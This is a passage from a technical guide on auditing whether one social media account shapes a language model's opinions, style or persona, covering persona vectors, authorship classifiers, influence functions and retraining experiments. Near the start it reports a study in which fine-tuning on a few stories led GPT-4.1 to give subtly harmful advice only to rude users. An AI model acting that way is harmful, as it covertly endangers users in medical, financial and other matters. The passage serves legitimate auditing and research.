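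*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the clearest numbers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In some, the helper gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The researchers then tested the model in 720 conversations with polite users and 720 with users who became rude. The conversations covered subjects such as medicine, finance and cooking.

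| Stories with harmful advice | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% |
| 100 of 6,000 (1.7%) | 0% | 16% |

The Assistant picked up a trait from human characters in fiction, even though the stories mentioned no AI. The researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model. They found the same pattern in a second model, Kimi K2.6, though that model gave some harmful advice to rude users even without this training.

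Another experiment suggests that a model can pick up an attitude that no character states. In these stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets but showed dislike for them through body language. After training on 4,000 such stories, the Assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Readers may also infer attitudes that an account never expresses directly, so an auditor should test for more than the opinions A has stated.

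The characters' resemblance to the Assistant mattered too. In one test, when told not to do something, helpful characters in the stories started talking about bees, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, but when a system prompt made the model unhelpful, it picked up more from the dismissive ones. This suggests that a calm columnist who explains things clearly could influence an assistant's manner more than an abrasive celebrity with the same training weight. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might then suppress the celebrity's manner but keep the columnist's.

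These findings only partly carry over to pretraining. GPT-4.1 was already an assistant, and the researchers trained it to produce the stories as its own replies. The stories also came at the end of training, with no other text to dilute them. The 100 harmful stories made up 1.7% of the fine-tuning set but would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. The effect of resemblance also appeared in base models fine-tuned on stories, so it doesn't depend entirely on earlier assistant training. But it is unknown whether text scattered through a normal pretraining run would have a similar effect, or how much of that effect would survive post-training.

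### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a way to look for a trait inside a model and in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To measure contempt, for example, the auditor uses a language model to write instructions that encourage or discourage contempt, along with a set of questions. The tested model answers the questions under both kinds of instructions, and the auditor records its activations. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

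v = mean(h | contemptuous answers) − mean(h | respectful answers)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, averaged over the tokens in an answer. If the method works, moving the activations in the direction of v makes the model more contemptuous, and moving them the other way makes it less so. The auditor should confirm this before using the vector to screen text.

To score a training text x, the auditor runs it through the model and measures how far its activations point in the direction of v:

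s(x) = h(x) · v / |v|

If a layer had only two activations, v might be (3, 4) and h(x) might be (2, 1). The dot product is then 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and the length of v is 5, so the text scores 10 / 5 = 2. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

Training on a high-scoring text may not change the model, because the model may already write that way. A better measure is the difference between the real text's score and the score of the model's own continuation. For a post by A, the auditor gives the model the first half, lets it write an ending, and subtracts that ending's score from the score of A's actual ending. If the average difference is 1.5 for A and 1.4 for similar accounts, training on A would probably not make the model much more contemptuous than training on the others would.

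The same calculation works for copies and discussion. The auditor can multiply each text's difference by its training weight, then compare the totals for A's own posts and for derived text to estimate which would push the model further toward the trait. This estimate is rough because the effects of different texts on a model don't simply add up.

A text's screening score can also reflect its subject rather than its effect on the model. An article that quotes A's insults and condemns them may score high for contempt, but training on it might make the model more critical of contempt. The auditor should read the highest-scoring texts and, if possible, train a small model on a sample to see whether the scores predict any change. Screening also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models, and it can only find traits the auditor thought to describe.

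A similar calculation could compare the assistant with A directly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) subtracted the average activations of many other characters from those of the default Assistant. The resulting direction closely matched the main way the characters differed from each other. An auditor could have a model imitate A and 200 comparable public figures, then rank the imitations by how close their activations are to the Assistant's. A high rank for A would justify further tests, but it might only mean that A writes the way assistants usually do.

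### Testing for one account's manner

An outside auditor can test a model's writing without access to its activations. The methods below work best with search, memory and hidden instructions switched off, because an account can affect answers without changing the model's persona, as when Grok searched for its owner's views.

#### Authorship classification

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) shows that a persona can leave a detectable trace in a model's writing. The researchers assigned personas to AI agents on a simulated social network, then trained a classifier on the agents' 145,090 posts and comments to recognize which persona wrote a text. For the 43 personas with at least 25 texts, it identified the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. But the agents had been told which persona to adopt, and the classifier could use what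 they wrote about as well as how they wrote. An account's accidental influence on a model would be much harder to detect.

To test for A's influence, the auditor trains a classifier on posts by A and by 50 other accounts that write about the same subjects at similar length. Before training, the auditor removes names, handles, links and hashtags, because the classifier would otherwise rely on them. The auditor also tests the classifier on posts about subjects absent from its training posts, to check that it has learned style and not topic.

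The auditor then asks the tested model and several comparable models to write short posts on neutral subjects, without mentioning A. Chat answers would be less suitable because they differ so much from social media posts that the classifier's choices could be meaningless. The classifier receives the posts in random order, without the models' names.

Suppose it attributes 6% of 1,000 posts by the tested model to A, but only 3% of 1,000 posts by a comparison model. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5. Random guessing among 51 accounts would pick A about 2% of the time, but the comparison model is a better baseline because ordinary AI prose may resemble A's style more than other accounts' styles.

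The auditor should calculate the same difference for the other 50 accounts. Any two models differ in style, so some accounts will show a difference by chance. A's difference would be the largest of the 51 by chance about 2% of the time, provided that A was no more likely than the others to come first for some unrelated reason.

A's recent posts could also resemble a chatbot's writing because A used the chatbot to draft them. The auditor should therefore train the classifier on posts from before A could have used a chatbot. For a newer account, it may be impossible to tell whether the account influenced the model or the model influenced the account.

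#### Distinctive phrases

Counting phrases is simpler than using a classifier, and the result is easier to explain. The auditor divides A's archive in half and looks for phrases that are, for example, at least five times as common in each half as in posts by the comparison accounts. The auditor should finalize the list before looking at any of the model's writing, because otherwise it is easy to find a few phrases that happen to match.

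This test needs a lot of text. Suppose the tested model uses the listed phrases 12 times in a million words and a comparison model uses them 4 times. Even if each use were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. At the same rates, five million words from each model would give counts of 60 and 20, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should also count how many different phrases appear, because one common expression could produce most of the difference.

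Lists made the same way for the comparison accounts show whether the tested model is closer to A in particular or just more informal. As with user-level inference, a clear match may still come from people who imitate A.

#### Attitudes in ordinary conversations

An auditor can best measure a model's attitudes through requests that don't ask about them. If A is known for mocking experts, the auditor can ask for help choosing between a doctor's advice and a friend's, or for a summary of a dispute between scientists and a politician. If A is known for optimism about technology, the auditor can ask for a business plan and count how many risks the model mentions. The requests should not name A or involve subjects A often discusses, because the aim is to find a general attitude rather than a memorized opinion.

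*Story Imprinting* offers a practical design in which one language model plays the user in multi-turn conversations with the tested model, and another judges the transcripts. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each of 12 scenarios. An auditor looking for a general attitude should use more scenarios and fewer conversations per scenario.

The judge should rate each transcript without knowing which model produced it, and two people should rate a sample to check the judge's accuracy. The questions should be specific, such as "Does the assistant belittle anyone?", because a judge asked whether the assistant sounds like A may rely on a stereotype of A. The auditor then compares the ratings with those of similar models, and with ratings for attitudes A isn't known for. If the tested model is more sarcastic than the others but also more anxious, formal and talkative, its developer may just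 have trained it differently.

Some conversations should include insults, disagreement or praise. The model in the *Story Imprinting* experiment never gave harmful advice to polite users, so an auditor who tested only polite conversations would have found nothing wrong. An account's manner may also depend on how people treat it. If A is friendly to admirers and vicious to critics, the auditor has to criticize the model to find out whether it has learned to do the same.

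## Using influence functions to trace answers to an account

Suppose a model asserts account A's claim that a new bridge is unsafe, or has picked up A's sarcasm. The auditor can use an influence function to estimate how much a given training text affected an answer, by predicting how the answer would change if that text had slightly more or less weight in training. Searching the corpus for similar passages can't establish this, because a passage can resemble an answer without having affected it. Influence functions require the model's parameters and training text, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model such as Grok.

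### The influence score

The auditor first chooses a query, the answer to explain, such as "The new bridge is unsafe". The query's loss is lower when the model assigns the query a higher probability. The gradient of that loss, g_q, has one number for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Each training text z has its own loss gradient, g_z.

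The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters that minimize the average loss over all N training texts. At that point, the gradients of the texts add up to zero. If a developer gives z a small extra weight ε, the gradients no longer balance, and the parameters have to shift by some amount Δ before they do. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H, a matrix that records how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters move. The gradients balance again when:

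HΔ + εg_z = 0

This gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g_z. The shift changes the query's loss by g_qᵀΔ, or −εg_qᵀH⁻¹g_z. The influence score is the change per unit of extra weight, with the sign reversed:

I(z, q) = g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z

A positive score means that more weight on z would make the answer more probable. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so it would raise the query's loss by about I/N. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention but notes that the original formulation has the opposite sign, so an auditor should check which one a program uses.

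Suppose a model has two parameters, H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the query's gradient is (2, 1). For a text with gradient (2, 0), multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (0.5, 0), so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a text with gradient (0, 2), the score is 1 × 2 = 2. Without the Hessian, the scores would be 4 and 2, and the ranking would flip. The first parameter's high curvature means the rest of the corpus constrains it tightly, so one text can't move it far.

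Real models violate the assumptions behind the formula. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may then be impossible to invert. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of a simplified Hessian. But this changes what the score measures. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a damped score approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to give a text less weight, while keeping the model's parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. That may differ from the effect of training a new model without the text.

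### Methods that use only the finished model

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, so every practical method simplifies it. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, which gives the wrong ranking in the example above.

TrackStar compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers to save space, then estimates curvature from how the gradients vary together across training texts and queries. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with 2 million. Both methods estimate curvature in one pass through the training data or a sample of it. EK-FAC uses another pass to improve K-FAC's estimate.

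According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC and took their results to suggest that the scores reflected surface features of the text more than its meaning.

### Methods that follow the training run

A text's effect also depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. In the simplest kind of training, each later step multiplies the text's remaining effect on a parameter by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the parameter's curvature. In the two-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 60% of the effect on the first parameter and 90% on the second.

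If the model trains on the two texts at the last step, their effects on the query are 0.4 and 0.2, the same ranking as gradient similarity. If ten more steps follow, the effects shrink to about 0.002 and 0.07. If the model trains on the texts at every step of a long run, the effects add up to 1 and 2, which are the scores from the influence formula. The formula therefore fits a long run with many passes through the same data. Most pretraining text appears only once or a few times, so its effect also depends on when the model trained on it.

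SOURCE approximates this process by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backward through every step to calculate the metagradient, which measures how the answer would respond to a small change in the weight of each training text. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that calculating a metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model and covers only one query. But the metagradient contains a score for every text in the corpus, so the auditor can use it to estimate the effect of removing any account.

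Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of these methods in "Bergson", a paper about the free software library of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on altered data, and checked how well each method's summed scores predicted the results for 50 queries.

| Method | What it needs besides the training text | Rank correlation with retraining |
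|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final model | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.26 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | Control of the training run | 0.98 |

Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to MAGIC that the auditor has the resources to run. But MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run. Llama's developers, for example, released only the final model, so an outsider could use these methods on their own fine-tuning of Llama but not on its pretraining.

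Ilyas and Engstrom also tested MAGIC's accuracy under narrow conditions. They removed random 1% subsets of the data and kept everything else the same, including the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The correlation was 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Retraining with a different random start would change some answers even if the data stayed the same, so an auditor who wants to know how A affects models trained on this corpus in general should average the scores from several runs. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard procedures don't, so a developer might have to modify the procedure first, and the scores would then describe the modified run. An account's posts also share a subject and a style, unlike the random subsets in the test.

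Methods that follow the training run and need less compute can make large errors if they assume the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, note that several methods assume plain gradient descent, although most developers now use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. They corrected one method to account for AdamW and compared its scores with the effect of leaving one example out of one training step.

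| Model | Learning rate | Correlation assuming gradient descent | Correlation after the AdamW correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Pretraining uses high learning rates and many steps, so the scores are probably least reliable there. If the developer trained on text in date order, the scores for A's early posts would be less accurate than those for A's recent ones. If the data was shuffled, the errors should affect old and new posts about equally.

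### Software and cost

Bergson supports all the methods in the comparison with retraining. It can save compressed gradients to disk, so an auditor with many queries doesn't have to recompute them. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another library that is on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. The library can also collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to the code.

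dattri-LLM can store a text's gradient for one layer either in full or as the layer's inputs and output gradients at each token. For a 30-token post and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the second option takes about 246,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the library is well suited to social media posts. It also scales to models with 110 billion parameters on four high-end graphics processors. However, each test run scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, about as much text as two novels. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus for a model that size would be a much larger job.

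The auditor doesn't have to score the whole corpus. In one experiment with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to estimate curvature. At that rate, 17,100 texts connected with A would take about five and a half hours, while 5 million texts would take 67 days.

### Scoring the account instead of single texts

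Attribution tools usually list the texts with the highest scores, but this list can miss an account completely. Suppose the auditor scales the scores so that removing a text with a score of 1 would make the answer about 1% less probable. If A's 100 posts score 0.02 each, they total 2. A news article that scores 1 has half as much influence as A's posts combined, but it could appear in a top-ten list while none of the posts do.

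The auditor should therefore add up the scores of A's posts and those of the derived text separately. The table uses the invented corpus from the section on counting, after deduplication.

| Text | Number of texts | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own posts | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Copies | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Discussion that supports A's claim | 9,000 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Discussion that undermines it | 7,000 | −0.001 | −7 |
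| All text connected with A | 17,100 | | 24 |

An exact copy has the same gradient as the original, so it gets the same score in any method that uses only the finished model. If the developer repeated a text in training, the auditor should multiply its score by the number of repeats. In this example, removing everything connected with A would make the answer about 21% less probable, and most of that effect would come from the copies. A text's score may not match the writer's stance toward A, since a critic who quotes the claim in full might make it more probable.

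The scores for the whole discussion sum to 2, the same as for A's own posts, but the positive scores total 9 and the negative scores total -7. Choi and colleagues point out that a sum near zero can mean either that no text in the group matters much or that strong effects cancel out. In tests on small image-recognition models, they found that estimates for a group tended to be less accurate when its members' scores varied more. They improved the predictions by dividing each group into clusters of images with similar effects and adjusting the weight of each cluster. An auditor should at least report the positive and negative totals separately.

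We can judge A's influence on an answer by comparing the total score of its posts with the totals for equal amounts of text by other accounts that write about the same subject. If A's posts total 2 and the totals for 50 similar accounts are between −0.5 and 0.7, A stands out. A percentage, such as 5% of the total influence, would make no sense because the formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of all the training texts add up to zero and so their scores do too.

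The auditor can also save time by scoring only a random sample of the discussion. A sample of 400 of the 16,000 texts would estimate their total score of 2 with a margin of error of about 1.5. Real scores are likely to vary more than this example assumes, making the estimate less precise. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the training data behind induction heads, small components that help a model continue repeated patterns. In the smallest model they tested, the top 10% of the texts with positive scores supplied up to half of the total positive influence. A small sample could easily miss most texts like these.

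The choice of query matters as well. The score for "The new bridge is unsafe" partly reflects text that taught the model to write about bridges at all. To remove this effect, the auditor can also score the rival statement, "The new bridge is safe", and subtract:

ΔI(z) = I(z, unsafe) − I(z, safe)

Sindlinger and colleagues call this the influence contrast. An auditor with 200 claims to test can average the contrasts into a single query, which is especially useful with MAGIC because each query takes about as much compute as a training run. If A affected some claims in opposite directions, those effects could cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also score a few claims individually.

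### Copies and other similar texts

The sum assumes that each text's effect stays the same when the developer removes the others. Posts and their copies violate this assumption badly. For example, a model with one parameter might learn the average of ten numbers. If five are copies of A's number, 1, and the other five are 0, the model learns 0.5. The influence formula predicts that removing one copy would lower the average by 0.05, so the sum predicts a drop of 0.25 for removing all five. The average would actually drop by 0.5, to zero. The sum is too small because the formula estimates the effect of removing each copy as if the other four were still in the data.

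In this model, if the copies make up a fraction α of the data, the sum predicts only 1 − α of the true shift. This error would be tiny if A's copies made up 0.1% of a corpus and affected the same parameters as everything else. But if half of all text about the bridge came from A, the error could be large for parameters that only text about the bridge affects. This is another reason to measure an account's weight topic by topic.

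The score for A's own posts also depends on whether the copies remain. A's 100 posts have a total score of only 2, partly because the 1,000 copies would still teach the model the same claim if those posts were removed. The auditor can therefore use a low score for the original posts to predict what would happen if the developer deleted only those posts, but not to determine whether the claim started with A.

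Summed influence scores can still rank groups well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of similar examples from five datasets and retrained a simple classifier after each removal. They used 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The predicted effects were often far too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99.

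One of their case studies grouped examples by the person who contributed them, which makes it unusually relevant to tracing answers to an account. The examples were meant to train a model to recognize whether one sentence follows from another, and each paired an existing sentence with one that a crowdworker had written. A crowdworker's influence was uncorrelated with the number of examples they contributed. In a second case study, about chemicals and diseases, the groups were examples labeled by the same automatic rule, and larger groups did have more influence. How well volume predicts influence therefore depends on the dataset.

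The high correlations may not hold for neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately tested groups of very similar examples, including on small neural networks, and found that the sum's correlation with retraining fell almost to zero in the hardest cases. They added a second term to account for interactions between examples. If u is the sum of H⁻¹g_z over the group and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, their estimate of the increase in loss after removal is:

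(1/N) g_qᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_q u

Doubling the number of identical texts doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The new term improved the correlation in all six tests, by up to 0.67.

This correction solves only part of the problem that copies cause. In the example with ten numbers, let the query's loss be half the squared distance between the model's average and 1. Removing the five copies would raise this loss by 0.375. The simple sum predicts 0.125, and the new term raises the prediction only to 0.156, because it still relies on the underestimated shift in the parameter. An auditor should treat the sum for a heavily copied account as a probable underestimate, but not a guaranteed minimum. Koh and colleagues found that underestimation was common but proved that it doesn't always occur.

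*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyzes methods that look for the most influential set of examples by scoring each one once and picking those with the highest scores. These methods can choose the wrong set because examples may amplify or cancel each other's effects. An auditor should therefore define A's group of texts by who wrote or copied them, not by their scores.

### Why normalized scores favor short posts

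Many programs divide each gradient by its size, so that a few texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results. This also gives a very short text as much weight as a long one. In the two-parameter example, a post with gradient (0, 2) has a score of 2, and an article with gradient (12, 5) has a score of 11. The gradients have sizes 2 and 13, so dividing by them changes the post's score to 1 and the article's to about 0.85. The post now ranks higher, although removing the article would change the answer more than five times as much.

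Sindlinger and colleagues saw signs of this in their results for Wikipedia facts. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, 22% had no finite verb, and most of these just mentioned the right place or person, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." An account's short posts could have the same advantage over long newspaper articles about the account.

Normalized scores can still help the auditor find texts to read, but they no longer estimate the effect of removal, so adding them up has no clear meaning. For the account's total, the auditor should use unnormalized scores and calculate each text's loss as a sum over its tokens, because averaging would also favor short posts.

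### Tests with known training text

The best test of whether influence functions find the right text in pretraining data is by Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026). They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, then trained models with and without those sentences. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained without the sentences got wrong. The removed sentences had probably taught the full model the answers to those queries, so a good attribution method should find them.

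The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, the researchers ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence contrast and counted how many of the top ten contained the target. The table shows the best result among the three methods for the models trained on the most text.

| Target | Example | Share of the top ten containing the target |
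|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% |
| Question word order, and words such as "anymore" | Which girls ran? I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, in a public-domain corpus | Paris is the capital of France | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Paris is the capital of France | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. A keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

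The results for facts are much better than chance, since ten random sentences out of 5 million would almost never include the right ones. But they would still mislead an auditor who read the list as a set of sources. In the top ten for Wikipedia facts, 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. For the claim about the bridge, the list might be mostly texts about the bridge that don't discuss its safety, or texts about A that never mention the bridge.

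Some of these sentences may really have influenced the answer. A model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to produce the word, whatever the question. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed many single mentions along with the sentences that named both entities, so those mentions could have contributed to what the full model learned. Facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting text lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other passed the test for being learned only by the full model. Each model was trained only once.

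It is uncertain whether larger models would give better results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an EK-FAC study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Different types of method also tend to disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on ranking the training data, but agreement between types was low and varied by task. An auditor who tries several methods and reports only the one that ranks A highest could make almost any prominent account look responsible. The auditor should choose the main method before seeing any results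 for A and report the other methods' results too.

### Tracing a trait or a style

A single query works poorly for a trait such as contempt, because the scores depend on the wording and subject of that one answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's loss with a measure of how strongly the model's activations point along a vector for the trait, such as a persona vector, and leaves the rest of the formula almost unchanged. Because a higher activation means more of the trait but a higher loss means a less probable answer, the auditor should check the sign of the scores again.

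Concept Influence and standard influence functions were compared on models fine-tuned on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. The highest-scoring examples were removed and the models retrained. Concept Influence was better at finding the examples that made the model malicious in general. In one case, a standard influence function picked out examples about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental words in the query, while Concept Influence picked out examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

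Kowal and colleagues also showed that the simpler persona-vector scores from the previous section are approximations of Concept Influence. Comparing a text with the model's own continuation was about 8 times as fast as Concept Influence, and scoring the text alone was about 20 times as fast. These shortcuts worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions but were less reliable when the link was indirect, as when training on wrong answers to math problems made a model malicious. An account's effect on a model's character could also be indirect, so the auditor should check the fast scores against Concept Influence on a sample. The experiments used fine-tuning data that was half harmful, which makes the cause much easier to find than it would be for an account that makes up 0.01% of a pretraining corpus.

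If the auditor has no vector for a trait, Bergson can build the query's gradient from ratings instead. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a second language model rates how strongly each one shows the trait. For account A, the second model could rate how much each answer belittles experts.

Style is likely to come from many passages at once. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested this with a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature by different authors. Their method takes a text that the model wrote and makes two altered copies of the model, one trained to make that text more probable and one trained to make it less probable. It then scores each training passage x by how much its loss differs between the two copies:

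s(x) = |loss of x in the first copy − loss of x in the second copy|

To check the scores, they trained the original model for one step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With one passage, a text-embedding search did better than their method. With 20 passages, their method changed the probability by 471% on average, compared with 259% for the embedding search, 61% for TrackStar and 43% for random passages. They also retrained the model without the top passages. Removing the passages chosen by their own method increased the loss most, but they tested this on only four generated texts.

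An auditor could apply this method to the posts that an authorship classifier attributed to A, then compare their scores with those of posts by imitators and similar accounts. The score ignores whether a passage made the generated text more or less probable, so summing the scores would measure the strength of A's connection to the style but not its direction. Keeping the sign of the difference would solve this, though Berdoz and colleagues didn't test that version for style.

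### What influence scores can support

Before relying on a method, the auditor should try it on answers whose source is clear. Suppose A once misspelled a politician's name and only A's followers repeated the error. If the model's answer contains the misspelling, texts that also contain it should have much higher influence scores than other texts about the politician. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work for A's opinions, which have many more possible sources.

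If the method passes, the most credible finding is a comparison, for example that A's posts and their copies have a higher total than the same amount of text from any of 50 similar accounts. The size of the effect is less certain, particularly for a heavily copied account. A low total is only weak evidence that A had no influence, because the approximation may have missed some.

Even an accurate score doesn't show that the model needed A's text. Chen and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training texts, starting with those that scored highest for the attention heads they were studying. The heads developed more slowly but eventually became about as strong as when nothing was removed, because the model could learn the same thing from many other texts. A could likewise have a high score for a popular opinion that the model would have learned anyway.

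Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. An auditor shouldn't publicly hold A responsible for a model's answers, or calculate a payment to A, from influence scores alone. A better use for the scores is to decide which groups of text to leave out when retraining a model. If the copies' scores total 20 and those of A's own posts total only 2, a test that removed only the posts would probably show little effect.

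## Retraining without the account

The most direct test of whether an account dominates a model is to retrain the model with only the account's training weight changed. Influence functions only estimate the result of retraining, so Sindlinger and colleagues used paired retraining to check them.

The test requires the corpus and the training code, so for a closed model only the developer can run it. It also requires many training runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or three and a half days on one high-end graphics processor. Five runs on each of eight versions of the corpus would take about 140 processor-days, which a university could afford. A single run of a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 50,000 times as much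 computation as one small run.

### Four corpora and two sets of weights

The auditor makes four versions of the corpus.

| | Derived text kept | Derived text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Own posts kept | Full corpus | Own posts only |
| Own posts removed | Derived text only | Neither |

The auditor then trains models on each version with flat weights, so that every text appears equally often, and again with weights based on engagement. If the developer won't share its weighting formula, weighting by the square root of engagement is a reasonable middle case. Engagement weights change the mix of the whole corpus, so a model trained with them may answer differently for reasons unrelated to account A. The auditor should therefore compare the effect of removing A under each weighting, not the raw scores.

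### How much text to remove

A narrow removal can leave enough text for the model to learn the same thing. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) showed this for factual knowledge in *Rewriting History*. They restarted training of two OLMo 2 models (1 and 7 billion parameters) from early checkpoints and changed the data from which the models had originally learned certain facts.

Replacing every document that named both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris, affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one affected 17% to 44% of the documents, and the models didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

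In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a 572-million-parameter English model that they trained further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers to each question.

| Persian training text | Reduction in text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 26.0% |
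| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |

Even with every Persian mention of the subjects gone, the model did better than the one with no Persian training, apparently because some knowledge carried over from English. An auditor should therefore look for translations of A's posts too.

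For account A, a narrow removal would cover A's posts, copies of them, and passages that discuss A's claims, while a broad one would cover every passage that mentions A. Running both makes sense because the narrow one may miss part of A's effect and the broad one may remove unrelated information. In long articles, the auditor should remove only the relevant passages.

Masking A's name is another option. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, and trained matched pairs of models with and without masking. Masking lowered accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, from 34.7% to 3.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 40.3% to 3.8% for one with 3 billion. The masking software missed 10–13% of the names.

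These drops probably overstate how much knowledge the masking removed, because Cohen and colleagues describe masking names in the test inputs as well, and a question about the birthplace of PERSON184 can't be answered without further context. An auditor could instead mask only A's name and handles in the training data and leave the test questions intact. If the model still produced A's claims, that would show it could do so without training data that attributed them to A by name.

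### Replacement text and placebo accounts

Removing text shortens the corpus, so the auditor should replace it with the same number of tokens by other people on the same subjects. For their multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents with less relevant ones of matching length from the next part of the training data, and left all other documents in their original order. Template sentences are a poor replacement. In the Persian experiment, neutral ones lowered accuracy more than deletion did, perhaps because the repetition harmed the model.

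If posts are weighted by engagement, each replacement post also needs the weight of the post it replaces. Otherwise the model might see each of A's posts 500 times and each replacement once, so the comparison would change the amount of repetition as well as the author.

The random removals by Oji and colleagues rule out the loss of 8% of the text as the cause of the drop in accuracy, but they don't show what happens when a corpus loses a prominent person. For that, the auditor needs a placebo account, B, which resembles A in volume, reach, subjects and dates but doesn't make A's claims. The auditor removes B and its derived text in the same way, then measures whether the model asserts A's claims less often. If removing A lowers the rate by 10 points and removing B lowers it by 3, only about 7 points are specific to A. Several placebos would be better, since one may be unusual.

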